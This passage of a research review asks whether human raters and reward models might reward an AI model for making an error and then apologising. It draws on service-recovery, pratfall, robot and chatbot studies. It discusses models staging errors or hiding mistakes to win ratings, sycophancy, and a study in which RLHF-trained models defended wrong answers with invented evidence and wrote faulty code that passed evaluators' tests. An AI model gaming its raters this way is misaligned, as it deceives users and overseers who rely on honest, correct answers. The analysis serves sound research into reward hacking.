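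Before-and-after studies don't show how customers would have rated the service if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose a guest rates a hotel 5.5 out of 7, then has a bad stay with an excellent recovery and rates it 6.0. Another good stay might have raised the rating to 6.2, but only a comparison group of guests who had one could show this. That good stay corresponds to a right-first answer in AI training, so studies with a separate no-failure group come closer to measuring the recovery premium.

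In the meta-analysis, longitudinal studies, which measure customers more than once, averaged .192 for satisfaction, while studies that measured them once averaged .042. In experiments with people other than students, the longitudinal average was .156, from only two samples, and the average for studies that measured once was −.149, from only three. Study design doesn't explain every result, since Maxham (2001) compared the same people before and after a failure and found no paradox, while Hocutt, Bowers and Donavan (2006) compared separate groups and found one.

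The wording of the question can also change the result. *The impact of the recovery paradox on retailer‐customer relationships* (2009) describes two role-playing experiments in which students imagined getting a faulty product from a video store. After a strong recovery, they were more satisfied with their relationship with the store than they would have been without the failure, but their satisfaction with the store itself only returned to its original level.

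Magnini looked for conditions that make a paradox more likely. More than 400 undergraduates read scenarios about a hotel stay that specified the guest's satisfaction before the failure. When the failure was severe, even a first-rate recovery was unlikely to restore that satisfaction. Guests who had experienced an earlier failure at the same hotel were harder to impress. People were more forgiving if the hotel could not reasonably have foreseen the problem, it seemed unlikely to happen again, and it affected the process of the service rather than its outcome.

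Magnini, Ford and colleagues (2007), in *The service recovery paradox*, concluded that the paradox can occur under the right conditions. They acknowledged testing only business students and one type of service. Their conditions are plausible, but the students read about a lost booking rather than experiencing one, and other studies also found the largest effects in hotels.

Repeated failures seem to use up any goodwill a recovery creates. Maxham and Netemeyer (2002) followed complaining customers through more than one failure and recovery. De Matos and colleagues take the study to suggest that good recoveries bring paradoxical gains only in the short run, because customers come to see repeated failures as the firm's fault. They count it as support for the paradox, but Magnini lists it among the studies that did not find one.

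Michel and Meuter (2008), in *The service recovery paradox*, analysed more than 11,000 interviews with bank customers about their actual experiences. They found a statistically significant paradox, but it was rare and the differences were not very large. Most dissatisfied customers never complain, and few of those who do get an excellent response. Michel and Meuter concluded that poor service followed by an outstanding recovery is not a viable strategy. They used single questions to measure attitudes, and privacy rules prevented them from checking what the customers later did.

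### What customers do afterwards

Rosário (2009), in *O Tratamento das Reclamações e a Recuperação de Clientes*, a master's thesis on complaint handling, analysed more than 48,000 contacts with a Portuguese bank's call centre and then looked at how profitable the customers were. Soon after a successful complaint, customers' profitability rose relative to that of customers who had not complained, but it later fell below it. People who complain may differ from other customers in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the recovery, but the timing is consistent with a gain that fades.

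A field experiment at Uber gives better evidence on cause and effect. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, studied 1.5 million riders in six large markets who arrived late. They set the threshold for lateness in each city to capture the latest 5% of trips, which usually meant arriving 10 to 15 minutes after Uber's estimate. They assigned riders to eight groups, half of which received a $5 coupon. Within each half, one group got no apology and the other three each got a different one: a basic apology saying that the trip had taken longer than estimated, one admitting that the estimate was Uber's fault, or one promising that the company was working on better arrival times. Uber sent the emails an hour after the trip, and the researchers tracked spending for 84 days.

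In the first week, the three apologies without a coupon changed riders' spending by between −0.2% and +0.7%, and none of these changes was statistically significant. The coupon without an apology raised spending by about 1.5%, even after subtracting its value, and adding the basic apology made no difference. The effect of apologies alone became more negative over time, and by day 84 riders who had received only an apology, with the three wordings pooled, were spending significantly less than riders who had received nothing.

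The experiment had no group with punctual trips, but Halperin and colleagues made that comparison separately by matching late riders with similar riders who arrived on time. Those with very late trips later spent 5% to 10% less. Together, the two results suggest that a rider who would have spent $100 after a punctual trip spends about $90 to $95 after a very late one. If the company also sends the coupon, the rider spends about $91 to $96, so the coupon recovers only a small part of the lost spending.

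The experiment isn't a decisive test of the paradox. Matching can miss differences between riders, an email with a $5 coupon is a much smaller gesture than a banquet with champagne, and only about 30% of recipients opened such emails. Still, the experiment shows that people can spend much less after a cheap recovery than after good service.

The researchers also varied the number of apologies sent to riders who had several late trips. A second apology with a coupon had no significant effect, and a third with a coupon reduced spending compared with stopping at two. Halperin and colleagues interpret an apology as an implicit promise to do better, which another late trip breaks.

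Their theory also explains why words alone might do so little. An apology is informative only if good firms are more likely than bad ones to make it. Suppose a customer thinks a firm is equally likely to be good or bad. If 80% of good firms and 40% of bad ones apologise after a failure, an apology raises the chance that the firm is good to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. If apologising costs nothing and every firm does it, the chance stays at 50%. A coupon costs money, so a firm that expects to keep the customer has more reason to send one.

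### What carries over to AI ratings

A language model gives up almost nothing by apologizing, so by this theory users should learn very little about the model from its apology. But the theory describes a customer who reasons carefully about motives. A rater may simply enjoy a gracious reply, and the rating will reflect that enjoyment whether or not it is justified.

Compensation is a larger obstacle to applying the paradox to preference ratings. Many of the recoveries in this literature leave customers with more than they would have had without the failure. Magnini quotes the case of a customer who complained about an expensive, disappointing software package. The shop manager refunded him, apologized, and offered a free month with two other packages and a 25% discount on either. Preferring that to an uneventful purchase isn't very paradoxical. The recovery premium excludes such extras, since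 a user who is first told "Sydney" still ends up with only the correct answer, "Canberra".

How a firm responds to a failure can matter even without compensation, however. Gelbrich and Roschk (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Organizational Complaint Handling and Customer Responses*, separated satisfaction with the handling of one complaint from overall satisfaction with the firm. Satisfaction with the handling depended mainly on the fairness of what customers received, while overall satisfaction depended slightly more on how fairly staff had treated them. Polite treatment was especially important in services and when the failure had not cost the customer money. Both conditions often apply to a wrong answer from a chatbot. But the meta-analysis covers customers who had complained, so it cannot show whether good treatment makes up for the failure.

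Magnini's conditions give a mixed prediction for the Sydney reply. The mistake is minor, and the model corrects it before the user can act on it, so it is more like a failure of process than of outcome. Both features would favour a paradox. But the model says the mistake was entirely its own and gives no reason to think it won't happen again. A recovery premium seems much less likely for a wrong drug dose, which would be both severe and avoidable.

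Evidence that the paradox disappears when researchers measure repeat purchases is only weak reassurance for AI developers. A hotel manager who learns that guests give good ratings after a recovered failure but don't come back has no reason to arrange failures. Training on ratings lacks this safeguard because the rating itself is the goal. Of the four averages, only the one for satisfaction was positive, and satisfaction is closer than repeat purchases to what RLHF rewards.

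An experiment on an auction website suggests that ratings may be unusually easy to influence with words. Halperin and colleagues describe a study by Abeler and co-authors (2010) in which bare apologies improved customers' ratings of a seller more than offers of money did. They suggest this could be because changing a rating takes customers very little effort, or because offering money in return for a better rating looked like a bribe. The study compared ways of making up for a bad experience, so it didn't test whether a bad experience followed by an apology can be rated higher than a good one. Still, its result means that the failure of bare apologies at Uber may not carry over to a thumbs-up button.

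The paradox is rare among bank customers, but that is also less reassuring for AI than for banks. Excellent recoveries are rare in business partly because they take staff time and money. A trained model could produce a polished apology in every conversation, so a small preference for graceful recovery that seldom matters to a bank could affect a large share of a model's training data.

Repetition might limit this, as it did for Uber's riders, but only if the rater notices the pattern. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day would probably tire of its mistakes. A paid annotator who compares unlabelled replies from several models may not know that the apologies keep coming from the same one, and could reward each recovery as if it were the first.

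## How people judge speakers and machines that correct themselves

Experiments in which people judge a single speaker, robot or chatbot after a mistake are more like an AI rater's task than surveys of hotel guests and bank customers are. How much each experiment can show about the recovery premium depends on the kind of mistake it used and whether some participants saw no mistake.

Some mistakes are slips, such as a typing error or a spilled drink, which don't make the speaker's answer any worse. Others are wrong answers, which give the listener false information, as the Sydney reply does for one sentence. Whether a study includes an error-free group matters as much as the type of mistake, because only studies that have one can show whether people prefer a corrected mistake to no mistake. Nearly all the evidence that people favour speakers who make mistakes over those who don't comes from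 slips.

### Spilled coffee

The best-known example is the pratfall effect, which Aronson, Willerman and Floyd (1966) described in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness*. They played male students at the University of Minnesota a tape of an actor posing as a contestant for College Bowl, an American quiz show. On some tapes he answered nearly every difficult question, and on others his performance was mediocre. Some students also heard him spill coffee on himself. Students liked the brilliant contestant more if he spilled the coffee, but they liked the mediocre one less. Aronson and his colleagues suggested that very able people can seem superhuman and distant, and that a blunder makes them seem more human.

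Unlike many chatbot studies, this experiment had a comparison group, students who heard the same performance without the accident. But the coffee spill had nothing to do with the contestant's quiz answers, which were equally good on both tapes, so the students never had to choose between a right answer and a wrong one that he later fixed. The closest equivalent in a chatbot would be a reply that correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital but misspells "capital".

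Jones (1987), in the psychology dissertation *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, called a blunder peripheral if it has nothing to do with the skill people are watching, and central if it is a failure of that skill. Jones proposed that peripheral blunders are more likely to make someone appealing. A model that names the wrong city when a user asks for a capital has made a clearly central blunder.

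The effect is also less dependable than its fame suggests, even for peripheral blunders. Jones repeated the quiz set-up with three levels of contestant ability and a computer mishap in place of the coffee spill. People preferred the contestant who blundered when he was incompetent or competent, but not when he was superior, nearly the reverse of the 1966 result. Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970) found that the effect also depends on the listener's self-esteem. If users think a chatbot is brilliant, a slip should help it according to the original experiment, but not according to Jones's.

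Jones also tested the opposite of a blunder, a sudden flash of insight. Like the blunder, it made contestants at the same two levels of ability more likeable, but not those at the top. People may warm to an ordinary performer who does something memorable, whether or not it is a mistake. If so, a model could get the same benefit by adding something clever to a correct answer.

### Clumsy robots

Robots can benefit from errors too. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) had people spend about 12 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. The robot asked ten interview questions and then gave instructions for building things with LEGO bricks. It made no errors with one group and eight with the other, four technical failures and four breaches of social convention. Typical examples of such errors are dropping an object, or confirming a drinks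 order and then asking for it again.

People liked the faulty robot significantly more than the perfect one. Mirnig and colleagues had also expected people to find it more humanlike and less intelligent, but neither difference was significant. The humanlikeness result fits poorly with the usual explanation of the pratfall effect, which is that errors make a distant figure more likable by making them seem human. The faulty robot may have been funnier, since laughter was a typical reaction to its errors.

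The robot's errors were not about its task, and the experiment varied only whether it made them, not how it recovered. Each person also met one version of the robot, and people who saw both might have judged them differently, as with Hsee's dinner sets.

Mirnig and colleagues also review experiments in which the errors did affect the task. In one, Ragni and colleagues (2016) had people compete against a robot in a reasoning task and a memory task. People rated the robot that made errors as less competent, reliable and intelligent than the error-free one, and they performed worse when it made errors, but they enjoyed the interaction more. This is the clearest exception to the rule that only slips help, although people may have enjoyed it more because an opponent that makes mistakes is easier to beat.

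A single thumbs-up doesn't record whether a user was rating their enjoyment of the conversation or their respect for the AI model. In a casual chat, an error could make users enjoy the conversation more but think less of the model. Developers could see the difference by asking raters about accuracy and enjoyment separately.

Two online surveys from the same review come closest to the full comparison of robots that fail at a task, robots that fail and then recover, and robots that make no mistake. Lee and colleagues (2010) found that a service robot's mistake strongly lowered people's ratings of both the robot and the service, and that recovery improved them. An apology made the robot seem more competent and likeable, while compensation such as a refund made the service more satisfying but left people hesitant to use the robot again. Brooks and colleagues (2016) found that people rated a failing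 robot rather negatively and a working one positively. The ratings became less negative when the failing robot asked a human for help or tried another approach, and how much they improved depended on the task, the risk and the severity of the failure. Recovery reduced the drop in ratings in both surveys, but Mirnig and colleagues mention no case in which a robot that recovered was rated above one that made no mistake.

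### Typos that a chatbot corrects

The strongest experimental evidence in favour of corrected errors comes from research on typos. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) compared agents that corrected a typo with agents that made none. Earlier studies had mostly found that typos make a writer seem less intelligent and less trustworthy, but they used finished emails and essays with the typos left in. In a live chat, people can watch the writer notice a mistake and fix it.

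In the first experiment, people thought they were talking about their well-being during the pandemic with a "research agent" called Angela, which was a simple scripted program. For half of them, Angela made two typos and corrected them, typing "helo" and then "*help", and a little later "talking" and then "*taking". Everyone then rated how human Angela seemed. The score combined four questions, including whether Angela would get a joke and whether Angela ever got tired at work.

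Later experiments replaced the program with human research assistants, or showed people only an agent's greeting, in which "else" appeared as "esle" and then correctly. The main results, on scales from 1 to 7, were as follows:

| Experiment | Humanness, no typo | Humanness, corrected typo | Helpfulness, no typo | Helpfulness, corrected typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chat with a program | 3.27 | 3.99 | 4.70 | 4.91 |
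| Live chat with a human | 3.58 | 4.31 | – | – |
| Screenshot of a greeting | 2.73 | 5.15 | 4.02 | 5.12 |
| Live chat that also tested uncorrected typos | 3.45 | 4.07 | – | – |
| Greeting that appeared line by line | 3.15 | 4.49 | 4.10 | 4.59 |

The increase in humanness was significant every time. Helpfulness is closer to what AI raters judge, but the evidence for it is more mixed. The corrected typo significantly raised expected helpfulness in the two greetings but not in the live chat. The formula used for the hotel results puts the chance that a random person who saw the corrected typo would expect more help than a random person who saw no typo at 73% for the screenshot, 59% for the line-by-line greeting and 54% for the live chat.

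Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that the live chat showed no clear gain because Angela asked questions and didn't solve any problems. The amount of other evidence may also matter, since people who saw only a greeting had almost nothing but the typo to judge, while people in the live chat had a whole conversation. A rater with a full answer to judge is more like the people in the live chat, and so might give little weight to a corrected slip.

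People in the greeting experiments also had to predict how useful the agent would be, since it hadn't helped anyone yet, and they based their guesses partly on how human it seemed. People who rate AI answers usually have the answer in front of them. If it is wrong or thin, a humanlike typo in the first line gives them little reason to call it helpful.

Typos made an agent seem more human only when it corrected them. In the experiment that tested this, agents that left their typos uncorrected scored 3.50 for humanness, about the same as agents that made none. Some people had overlooked the mistakes. When asked what the agent had mistyped, 38% of those who saw uncorrected typos answered wrongly, compared with 15% of those who saw corrected ones. Excluding the people who answered wrongly did not change the result.

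The experiments can't show that the error itself was necessary. An agent that corrects a typo also sends a second message and appears to reconsider what it wrote, and no group saw an agent do these things without first making a mistake. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that other visible changes, such as deleting a phrase or changing one's mind halfway through, could have the same effect. In that case, a model could seem thoughtful by improving a sentence that was already correct.

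Zhou and Hu's experiment with visible typing, in which the edits were mostly changes of wording, fits this idea but is too small to settle it. They analysed data from only 11 of the 20 people they recruited. Six preferred the agent that edited its text, three preferred the fast agent, and two preferred the agent that only hesitated. If all 11 had chosen at random, the editing agent would have received six or more votes about 12% of the time. Its advantages over the fast agent in competence, friendliness and naturalness were not statistically significant either. One participant found its imitation of human behaviour a little creepy, and another advised hiding the corrections.

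### When people know it is a chatbot

Most participants in the typo experiments didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or a program, while people who rate AI answers nearly always know. The experiment with the line-by-line greeting tested how much this matters by introducing Angela as a new employee, as an AI chatbot, or with neither label.

Making and correcting a typo raised an unidentified agent's humanness rating from 3.14 to 4.97. It raised a known chatbot's rating from 2.53 to 3.25, a clear gain but less than half as large. So a known chatbot that corrected a typo seemed about as human as an unidentified agent that made none. The gain in expected helpfulness did not differ detectably between the three descriptions of the agent, so a corrected typo seems to improve people's opinion of a chatbot even when they know it is one.

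People don't expect corrected typos to help an agent. In a pilot study, Bluvstein and colleagues asked 403 people how interested customers would be in engaging with each kind of agent. Participants predicted 3.80 for agents that made and corrected typos and 5.76 for agents that made none, and only 18% could think of a situation in which a typo might help. The pilot asked about interest and the main experiments about humanness, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But in additional analyses, corrected typos fairly consistently made people more interested in talking to the agent again, more willing to take its advice and more willing to reward it. A developer therefore couldn't rule out a preference for corrected mistakes just by asking raters whether they would reward mistakes.

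Typos from a language model may have a different effect from Angela's. Bluvstein and colleagues point out that such errors may be uniquely humanizing because hitting a neighbouring key suggests fingers and a keyboard. Their participants also did not take the typos as a sign of general incompetence, perhaps because everyone makes them. The researchers say it is unclear whether incorrect information or more frequent errors would produce the same results. They add that users might find a more machine-like agent more helpful for tasks where machines outperform people, such as looking up information. Answering a question about a country's capital is one of those tasks.

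*Artificial Normality* (Brendel, Lichtenberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that users find a minor error more normal when it comes from a humanlike chatbot. They are then less likely to look for its cause, and their satisfaction falls less. Two experiments generally supported this account. A corrected typo might therefore make users more forgiving of a later error by making the chatbot seem more human, although neither team tested the two in sequence. Even then, seeming human would only reduce the drop in satisfaction, which a chatbot could avoid entirely by not making the error.

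### When the answer is wrong

The chatbot experiments on wrong answers mostly compare ways of recovering. In Sen and Lee's study of Drew, the sociable bot with the false health claim, people rated Drew higher on expertise as well as trust when it corrected itself than when the expert chatbot or the web page corrected it. Drew's expertise rating was 5.52 out of 7 after self-correction, 4.72 after correction by the expert chatbot and 4.78 after correction by the web page. All three corrections reduced belief in the false claim by about the same amount. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility.

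But Sen and Lee measured trust only at the end. If people would have given an error-free Drew 6.0 for trustworthiness, self-correction, at 5.59, limited the loss to about 0.4 points, compared with about 1.2 for the other methods. If the error-free score would have been 5.0, self-correction produced a gain of about 0.6. The data fit both cases, but some people in the self-correction group said their trust had not fully returned, which fits the first case better. The degrees of freedom in the tests also imply that Sen and Lee analysed only about 102 of their 120 recruits.

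The participants' comments help explain why self-correction did better. Several took it as a sign of honesty, or as evidence that Drew checked its claims and would learn from the mistake. One wrote that "misinformation on a small scale makes the bot feel more real", which seems to be the typo effect extended to a false claim. But one person decided, when the expert chatbot exposed the error, that Drew's earlier friendliness had been a cover for lying, so a warm manner can count against a chatbot if someone else finds the mistake.

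Rapport may also affect how people receive a correction. When Drew made the correction itself, people who had disclosed more about themselves changed their minds more (a correlation of .38). This relationship did not appear when the correction came from elsewhere. The finding could matter for companion chatbots, whose users often share personal details. But Sen and Lee measured changes in belief and did not ask whether people with more rapport would rate the whole conversation higher because of the error.

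Ashktorab and colleagues asked people why they chose one chatbot apology over another. Half of those who chose an apology with an explanation said they valued the explanation. Only about 16% said they liked the chatbot's acknowledgement of its mistake, and about 5% mentioned its ability to correct itself. If those proportions carried over to AI ratings, raters would value the useful information in a correction more than the admission of error. An answer that is right from the start can include such information too, as the Canberra reply does.

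The same apology could also put people off. Of those who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% complained of unnecessary information and 12% of excuses or blame-shifting. Some found the empathetic apologies patronizing or grovelling. Among those who chose the bare "I'm sorry", 61% praised it for being short. The Sydney reply's effusive apology would probably divide these participants.

People who enjoy casual conversation with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathetic apologies, and people who don't were more likely to choose the bare one. Enthusiastic users might therefore rate a warm recovery higher than people who just want the answer would.

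The study also tested apologies under unusually good conditions. Alice had already spotted each mistake, the repair always worked, and she thanked the chatbot whichever apology it gave. Even so, people were more willing to trust the chatbot's next answer after the wrong reservation time than after the invented citation or the stereotyped career advice.

Cheng and colleagues' participants seem to want the opposite, since they ranked an explicit "Correction:" below a smooth change of direction and a joke. This may be because of who noticed the problem. Alice had complained, so an acknowledgement was due. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, nobody had complained, and the error was only a few words old when the larger model took over. The Sydney reply is more like that experiment, because the model interrupts itself before the user has said anything.

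The two styles that people liked better also made the error less noticeable. The smooth version used a bridging sentence of at most 12 words, and the humorous version treated the wrong opening as a deliberate detour. The ranking is weak evidence because there were only 15 participants, but it suggests that raters could dislike visible corrections and still reward a model for covering up a mistake. That would be a problem for honesty, although it would give the model no incentive to make the mistake.

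### Polite and wrong

The Sydney reply appeals partly because it is warm, so it matters whether warmth can make up for an error. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 59 engineering students and two robots that looked nothing like people: a robotic arm that fetched coloured cubes, and a small wheeled robot that visited rooms in a maze to find the letters of a word. Each student used four versions of one robot, covering every combination of polite or strict and correct or faulty. The polite versions introduced themselves and offered choices, while the strict ones just gave instructions.

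With the arm, being correct mattered far more than being polite. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median trust score was 5 for the strict arm that worked and 1.25 for the polite arm that didn't. Their satisfaction scores were 4 and 2. Politeness didn't improve ratings of the faulty arm, which scored slightly but not significantly lower when it was polite than when it was strict.

The abstract reports that the correct, strict robot beat the polite, faulty one in both experiments. The detailed results support this only for the robot arm. With the wheeled robot, the two versions had the same median scores for trust and satisfaction, and the polite, faulty one scored slightly higher on enjoyment. None of these differences was significant. Students rated the wheeled robot highest when it was both polite and correct, so politeness seems to have improved ratings of good performance but not made up for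 faults.

The design probably made the polite arm look worse, because that arm's error was more annoying. The polite arm let the students choose a colour and then brought a cube of a different colour, so it visibly disobeyed them. The strict arm chose the order itself and merely brought the cubes in an inconvenient sequence. Neither robot apologised or corrected itself, so the experiment tests warmth before and during an error but not graceful recovery from one.

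Kumar and colleagues contrast their results with the popularity of Mirnig's clumsy NAO, and note that their students experienced every version, while many earlier studies used separate groups. This contrast fits the prediction that people judge an error more harshly when they can compare it with a correct performance. But the robots, the tasks and the seriousness of the errors also differed, so comparing the two studies can't isolate the effect of seeing every version.

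### Watching a machine get it wrong

Research on forecasting gives another reason to doubt that people reward machines for wrong answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. In their experiments, participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether to bet their own payment on the model's next forecasts or on a person's. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

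These errors were real wrong answers with money at stake, so the experiments were a more demanding test than asking people whether they like a chatbot. However, the model never acknowledged or corrected its errors, and the control group had seen no forecasts rather than perfect ones. The results show that seeing a machine make mistakes can make people less willing to use it, but not how much of that willingness a good correction would restore.

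Later experiments narrowed the claim. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. People's reluctance to use algorithms therefore seems to depend on having seen the errors and having no control over them, rather than on a general dislike of algorithms.

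Chatbot users have some control, because they can object and ask again. They may also expect occasional errors from a chatbot more than people in 2015 expected them from a statistical model. For both reasons, a corrected error could lower people's opinion of a chatbot less than it would lower their opinion of a forecasting model.

People who rate a system lower after an error may still keep using it, just as hotel guests who gave high ratings did not always return. Mirnig and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which a robot guided people out of a dangerous area. After its first error, people's attitude towards the robot became significantly more negative, but they were no less likely to follow it the next time.

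### After more than one mistake

A model that learned to stage errors would make them repeatedly, so research on repeated failures is especially relevant. Sen and Lee summarise work on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to fully restore people's trust after several violations. Recovered trust often settles slightly below its original level. Sen and Lee's own experiment covered a single error, and they say it is unknown whether self-correction keeps working after several.

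Evidence of real improvement seems to restore trust better than words do. Sen and Lee also cite research in which people's trust in a robot rose above its initial level after the robot showed that it had updated its behaviour. Berger and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on advice from an algorithm after they had become familiar with it and seen it err, but a demonstration that the algorithm could learn offset this effect.

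Comparing people's trust with its level before the failure has the same weakness as the before-and-after studies of customers, even though a rise above that level looks very much like a recovery premium. People may also be responding to the improvement, which a policy that keeps staging errors couldn't sustain.

Timing may also matter. Gompei and Umemuro (2015) found that a robot's speech errors could make it seem less sincere if they came early in an interaction, but more familiar if they came later. People might therefore judge a chatbot more harshly for a wrong answer at the start of a conversation than for one after ten good replies. These were speech errors, though, and a factual error such as a wrong drug dose is unlikely to make a chatbot more likeable at any point.

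Research has not found a single best way for a robot to handle its errors. Kumar and colleagues cite one experiment in which people responded better to a robot that acknowledged its malfunction in a friendly way, and another in which people preferred a robot that ignored its errors to one that politely acknowledged or explained them. If raters are equally divided, a reward model trained on their choices might learn only a small preference for visible correction, or none.

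The table lists the main experiments, with slips first and wrong answers or failed tasks after them.

| Study | Kind of error | Error-free group? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aronson and colleagues | Spilled coffee | Yes | Students liked the able contestant more and the mediocre one less |
| Jones | Computer mishap | Yes | People preferred blunderers, except at the highest level of ability |
| Mirnig and colleagues | Slips unrelated to the robot's task | Yes | People liked the faulty robot more and found it no less intelligent |
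| Bluvstein and colleagues | Corrected typos | Yes | Agents seemed more human, and more helpful in some experiments |
| Zhou and Hu | Cosmetic edits | Yes | Six of 11 people preferred the editing agent; rating differences not significant |
| Kumar and colleagues | Wrong robot actions, not corrected | Yes | A correct, strict arm beat a polite, faulty one; no clear difference for the wheeled robot |
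| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | Inaccurate forecasts, not corrected | No | People who saw the model err relied on it less than people who saw no forecasts |
| Sen and Lee | False health claim, later corrected | No | People trusted the bot more if it corrected itself than if others did |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Stereotyped, invented or incorrect answers, all corrected | No | People preferred apologies with an explanation overall |
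| Cheng and colleagues | Wrong opening words, corrected at once | Not in the ranking of recoveries | People liked explicit correction least |

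## What raters and AI judges reward besides correctness

Most experiments on chatbots and robots asked people for their impressions of a speaker. RLHF research has measured which features make one answer beat another, which is closer to the question here. Several of these features have little to do with being right. Warmth, agreement with the user and length should help the Sydney reply, or a longer version of it. A preference for confident answers should hurt it. Raters' failure to notice errors should hurt it too, because a mistake they would have missed doesn't lower the model's rating until the model admits it.

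Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used a formula that adds such biases together. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from a set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted which reply the human had chosen:

P(A beats B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

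Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B has more, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight raters seem to give that feature. If A is the Sydney reply and B is the Canberra reply, the sum in brackets is the recovery premium on the reward scale. Suppose the weights were 0.2 for empathy, 0.2 for truthfulness and 0.1 for confidence. The Sydney reply would gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, for a premium of −0.1, and raters would choose it about 48% of the time.

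Those weights are invented, but the real ones were also small. No single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, and a rise from 50% to 56% equals 0.24 on the reward scale. The formula still correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Raters in this dataset seem to have responded to many weak influences, so a slight preference for warmth could decide a comparison if the other influences nearly cancelled out.

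### Agreement, warmth and length

Sycophancy means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a false belief. Sharma and colleagues found that, other things being equal, replies were more likely to be preferred if they matched the user's beliefs and preferences. This match was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthful replies were also more likely to be preferred.

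Agreeing with the user can't help the Sydney reply, because the user asks a neutral question. It could help if the user objected, because a model that had answered "Sydney" could then tell the user they were right, while a model that had answered "Canberra" would never get that chance.

The evidence on warmth is less clear. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people in three samples read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Perceived sycophancy was associated with perceived empathy. Among the components of sycophancy, excitement was associated with favourable impressions and obsequiousness with unfavourable ones. The Sydney reply has some of both, with a lively exclamation mark and the phrase "entirely my own mistake", which is close to the grovelling that put off some of Ashktorab and colleagues' participants.

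In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to make them more flattering while changing as little else as possible. A plain answer about the benefits of exercise, for example, became one that began "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" Three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority chose the flattering version only about half the time, so on average these people neither rewarded nor punished flattery. If apologies work the same way, warmth alone would not raise human ratings, although praising the user and blaming oneself may have different effects.

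When Bharadwaj and colleagues padded answers with redundant phrases, AI preference models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time. But a correct answer can be as long and warm as one that recovers from a mistake, so a bias toward length or warmth rewards staged errors only if it is easier for the policy to produce long, warm answers after a mistake than without one.

### A taste for confidence

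*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) provides the main evidence that raters like answers that sound confident. The researchers told several language models to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously and uncertainly, and hid these instructions from the raters. One group of people scored the answers' overall quality, another marked specific errors, and a third scored assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

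The correlation between assertiveness and quality was 0.68. Raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers' check found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Part of the correlation between assertiveness and rated quality may be due to refusals. Telling the model to be cautious raised its refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalised refusals more than any other error. The direction of causation is also unclear, because people may perceive good answers as more assertive.

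How much this hurts the Sydney reply depends on whether a correction sounds unsure. The reply names first Sydney and then Canberra as the capital without hedging, unlike the cautious answers. But the reader sees it withdraw the first claim a moment later, which probably makes the next one less convincing. A brisk "Correction: Canberra" might lower the rating less than an effusive apology.

In a separate experiment with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Factual errors lowered it much less than refusals did. If raters give little weight to facts, a false sentence lowers the Sydney reply's score only slightly, and a modest liking for the apology could make up for it.

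But Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an early opinion of an answer and let it influence their judgement of everything else. When raters saw answers that the model had written for a different question, they rightly marked them as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although being off topic doesn't make a statement false. The Sydney reply opens with a mistake, which could lower raters' opinion of the rest of it.

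### Mistakes that raters miss

Raters can only penalize errors they notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes models' errors harder to notice. They trained small models with a standard RLHF method and paid people to judge whether the models' answers were correct.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct judgement. One version of the training used a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another used one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether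 a program worked and could run it.

| | Reading, general reward model | Reading, task-specific reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval by evaluators | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | +18.3 points |

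The models' accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

A simple calculation shows what this means for corrected errors. Give a right-first answer a reward of 0. Let c be the cost of an error that the rater notices, q the chance that they notice it without help, k the share of the cost that remains after a correction, and w the credit for a gracious apology. Then:

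reward for an uncorrected error = −qc

reward for a corrected error = w − kc

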